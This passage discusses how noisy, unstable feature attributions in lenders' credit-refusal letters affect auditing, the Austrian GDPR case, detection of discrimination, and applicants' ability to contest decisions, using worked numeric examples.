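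An auditor who reruns the explainer on the March model should get the reason the lender put in its letter. If the rerun gives a different reason, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the letter was wrong or the explainer was noisy. Suppose the true gap between the top two attributions is 0.4, and random sampling gives the estimated gap a standard error of 0.4. A run then puts the wrong feature first about 16% of the time. Taking four times as many samples would halve the standard error and reduce this rate to about 2%. Fixing the explainer's random seed would make every rerun match the letter, but the letter would still have a 16% chance of being wrong. Auditors should therefore ask for reruns with different seeds.

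Frequent retraining also makes a model harder to check from outside. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, calculated with the same rule, so that the customer could compare her score with them. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a general requirement. But a lender that retrains every month would have only about one month of scores from the same rule, and a year of comparisons would span a dozen models.

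The argument from equal treatment is that similar applicants should get similar reasons. US law forbids lenders to treat people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex, but it has no general rule that similar applicants must receive matching refusal letters. Noisy reasons can still make discrimination harder to find. Suppose a lender's model gives debt ratio as the main reason to 60% of refused women and 40% of refused men with similar finances. If noise in the explainer swaps the top two reasons in 30% of letters, the shares become 54% and 46%. The gap falls from 20 points to 8, so an investigator would need about six times as many letters to detect it.

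This is a good reason to remove noise, but it does not justify giving applicants reasons that are more alike than the model's treatment of them. With a threshold at 0.43, the model applies different rules to two people with debt ratios of 0.42 and 0.44. Averaging their explanations would hide that difference from them and from an investigator. If the lender thinks the difference is unfair, it should smooth the model so that the two applicants get similar treatment as well as similar letters.

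Stable reasons can also help someone contest a decision. An applicant who is given one reason in March and a different one when she complains in May has to start her argument again, and may suspect that the lender is inventing reasons. The lender can prevent this without changing how it builds models, by keeping the March model and using it to answer every question about the March decision.

Sometimes the applicant would benefit from knowing that the reasons are unstable. If one model ranks card utilisation first and an equally accurate model ranks debt ratio first, she has grounds to question a claim that her card use makes her a risk. She probably couldn't overturn the refusal that way, since she scored 2.3 points under both models. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR ruling explicitly requires the lender to tell her about the second model, and she wouldn't learn of it from a letter that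 gives one stable reason.
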